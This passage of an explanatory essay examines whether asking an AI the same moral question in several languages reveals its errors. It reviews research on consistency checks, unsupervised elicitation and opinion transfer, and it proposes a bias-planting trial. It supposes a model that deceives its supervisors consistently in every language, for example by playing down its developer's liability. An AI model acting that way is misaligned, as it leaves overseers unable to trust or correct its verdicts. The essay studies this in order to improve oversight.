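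More agreement isn't always good news, because it can come from shared mistakes as well as from fewer mistakes. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, a model's languages shared more of their mistakes as models grew larger and more accurate. Suppose a later system makes only 100 errors in 1,000 verdicts, of which 90 are shared, and the check flags 9 of the other 10 along with 2% of the correct verdicts. The supervisor accepts 973 verdicts, of which 91, or 9.4%, are wrong. The check lowers this system's error rate by only about a fifteenth, compared with about a quarter for the first system.

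The later system is still the better one to use, and its flagged verdicts are still worth reviewing, since a third of them are wrong. But the supervisor now learns very little from the check about the verdicts it doesn't flag, which are the ones they most want to be sure about.

Harder checks may last longer. One of those that Fluri and colleagues used asked for four linked forecasts about two events, A and B, which should satisfy

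P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

GPT-4 still strongly violated this on 58.8% of the questions, compared with 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Fluri and colleagues also expect that, as models improve, only a deliberate search will find the remaining rare failures. For the cross-lingual test, that could mean changing the wording or facts of the daughter's case until the system's answers in two languages differ.

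### An insight and a stable mistake

When a verdict seems wrong to the supervisors, agreement doesn't help them tell whether the mistake is the system's or their own. A system with better moral judgment than theirs would repeat its verdict in every language, and so would one with a fixed bias.

An experiment with known answers shows that two consistent judges can differ in accuracy. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. Five human annotators never contradicted themselves but were right only 60% of the time, when a coin toss would give 50%. A language model was right about 80% of the time after the researchers drew out its ability without human labels. If nobody had known who wrote the posts, the annotators could easily have concluded that the model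 was wrong wherever it disagreed with them.

### Whether honest systems are more consistent

A system that misleads its supervisors could do so in every language without coordinating its answers, because the same weights produce the answers in all ten languages. If training had left a model with a tendency to play down its developer's legal liability, it could do so in Korean as well as in English.

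A common reply is that consistency is easier for a truthful answerer. Fluri and colleagues suggest on this basis that consistency tests might help detect dishonest models, although they present it as an assumption and didn't test it. Cross-examination relies on the same idea. A witness who took the ferry can describe the weather, the queue and the ticket office from memory, while one who invented the trip has to make up details that fit both each other and the records. Ten statements form 45 pairs that might conflict, and a hundred form 4,950, so each new question makes lying harder.

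Asking the same question in ten languages hardly adds to that burden, because the liar has to keep only one answer consistent. The argument better supports asking many different but connected questions, such as what the daughter should have done if the care home had been poor, or whether a son would have owed the same. It is still weaker for moral verdicts than for ferry trips, because few outside records could contradict a moral verdict. A rule of always siding with the parents would be easy to apply consistently, however bad it was. A more capable system would probably also be better at keeping a false story consistent.

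### Drawing out moral judgments through coherence

The method that Wen and colleagues used on the blog posts tests a richer kind of consistency than agreement between translations. It is called Internal Coherence Maximization, and it works on pretrained models, which have learned from text but have had no preference training. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels for many cases at once that gets a high score on

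score = α × (sum over all cases of log P(label, given the case and all the other labels)) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all follow one idea. The second part penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct.

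The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or changes one at a time and removes contradictions. It keeps any change that raises the score and occasionally, but less and less often, one that lowers it. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels. On a test of common misconceptions, a model trained this way was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 92.0% for one trained on correct labels. On picking the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies, a model trained this way scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for one trained on crowdworkers' labels.

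Wen and colleagues also tested the method on a task designed to make it fail. They pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun and asked the model to find the better poem in each pair. The method did no better than chance, because it can only draw out ideas that are already prominent in the model. For moral judgment, this raises the question of whose idea of right and wrong is prominent in a model trained mostly on English text.

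Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied the method to moral judgments with four open models. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments, every model's labels were right at least 81% of the time. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, another benchmark, the method raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 65% to 86% and Mistral 7B's from 67% to 96%. The gains were smaller when the models judged which of two outcomes was more pleasant, and both models ended at 60%. They conclude that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning abilities that researchers can bring out without human supervision.

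Here "right" means matching people's judgments. Norm Bank contains about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments and doesn't claim that they are correct. English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom wrote the short ETHICS scenarios. ETHICS includes a scenario only if enough annotators agreed about it, for example four out of five, and its longer cases come from the Reddit forum about quarrels. Norm Bank includes material from ETHICS, so the two results are not fully independent.

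High accuracy on these benchmarks therefore shows that the method can recover what English speakers largely agree on. ETHICS includes a statement about someone who fed expired meat to a neighbour's dog, but the daughter's case would probably never have passed the filter. A model that had absorbed the common opinions in its English text would do well on both benchmarks, so the scores don't show whether a model is reasoning morally or repeating those opinions. The results do suggest that models already have much of this outlook before preference training, so removing that training wouldn't be enough to remove a shared English-centred view.

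A further test covered 8,094 statements that people of various identities have, or should have, rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The error rate fell from 12.0% in pretrained models and 9.9% in chat models to 4.1% with the method. But a model that agreed with every statement would presumably make no errors. Models also made fewer errors on statements that people *should* have a right than on statements that they *do* have it, and some errors on the latter may reflect governments' denial of those rights.

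Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested several methods that use few or no human labels, including a less compute-intensive relative of Internal Coherence Maximization, on political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement had unrelated labels for truth and political leaning. Even when asked for truth, almost every method sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth. When the researchers added a note to a maths problem saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.

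Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but every method was about equally confident about both. The models are from 2024, and Canavan and colleagues admit that such a mixture is unrealistic. Still, they warn that a method could pick up the wrong idea without anyone noticing until the failure became catastrophic. That worry applies directly to moral verdicts, which often have no answer key to reveal the mistake.

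### Testing for a shared source

A supervisor who suspects that all ten answers repeat one view can test for it by changing something that the languages have in common.

The most direct change is to the training text. Researchers could train one model almost entirely on Korean and another almost entirely on Swedish, using different raters for each, then ask each about the daughter in its own language to see whether the verdicts still match. The experiment would be expensive, and there may not be enough text in either language to make a model as capable as the leading ones. The researchers would also have to remove translated English, including text that other models had written.

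Panels of native speakers could supply judgments that don't come from a model. Each member would agree not to ask a chatbot, read the case in their own language, and write down a verdict and a reason before seeing the model's answer. With 100 people per panel, the share who clear the daughter would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to tell a community that mostly clears her from one that mostly condemns her. For legal questions, the panel should consist of lawyers from the country concerned.

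Korean speakers wouldn't have to be better judges than the model overall to help supervise it. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using language tasks with known answers. The stronger models gained more when their mistakes differed more from the weaker models' mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. The weaker model got some questions right that the stronger one got wrong even after training on correct labels. When trained on the weaker model's labels instead, the stronger model got 42% of these questions right. Korean speakers may similarly know something about what a father in Busan can expect that a generally more capable model has missed.

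Comparing reasons as well as verdicts is an easier check. A model might clear the daughter in both Korean and Swedish but for different reasons. If it weighs a parent's claim to live with his children in Korean, and reasons in Swedish that adults may run their own lives, it has at least considered more than one view of the family. If it gives the Swedish reason in all ten languages, its answers probably express a single outlook. Reasons also help in telling an insight from a stable mistake, because a supervisor can sometimes check the steps of an argument they would never have thought of. But a model may give reasons that played no part in its verdict. Canavan and colleagues also cite research in which training on human feedback made models more convincing without making them more accurate.

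The clearest test of the cross-language check would be to give a model a known one-sided view and see whether the check detects it. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) ran the closest experiment in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* They first asked 15 models, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, whether they agreed with 239 political statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. The six models that answered consistently enough to analyse showed few differences between languages, and those differences didn't match the ones that surveys find between countries.

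The agreement across languages could have meant that the models had one set of opinions for all languages, or a separate set for each that happened to match. To find out, the researchers used preference training on English party manifestos to push two models left or right. If the sets had been separate, only the English answers should have moved. Instead, the opinions shifted almost uniformly in all five languages.

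A cross-lingual check would therefore probably have passed both the left-leaning and the right-leaning versions of a model, even though they contradicted each other. Weeber and colleagues weren't testing the check, however. They compared average positions on each issue, not individual verdicts, and the five languages are all Western European. A full trial would go further, and for now it is only a proposal:

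1. Take a model and use English examples to train one copy to side with parents in family disputes. Train a second copy on Swahili examples, and leave a third as it was.
2. Ask all three about several hundred family disputes in ten languages. Include legal questions with known answers, some of which go against the parents.
3. Give the answers to testers who don't know which copy is which, and have them run the check.
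4. Count how many of the verdicts changed by the training the check flags.

If the English-trained copy sided with parents only in English, the check would flag many of its verdicts, which would show that it works against that kind of bias. If the copy sided with parents in every language, the check would flag few or none. The Swahili-trained copy would show whether a bias spreads as easily from a language with little training text. The count of flagged verdicts would also replace the screening example's assumption that the check never flags a shared error.
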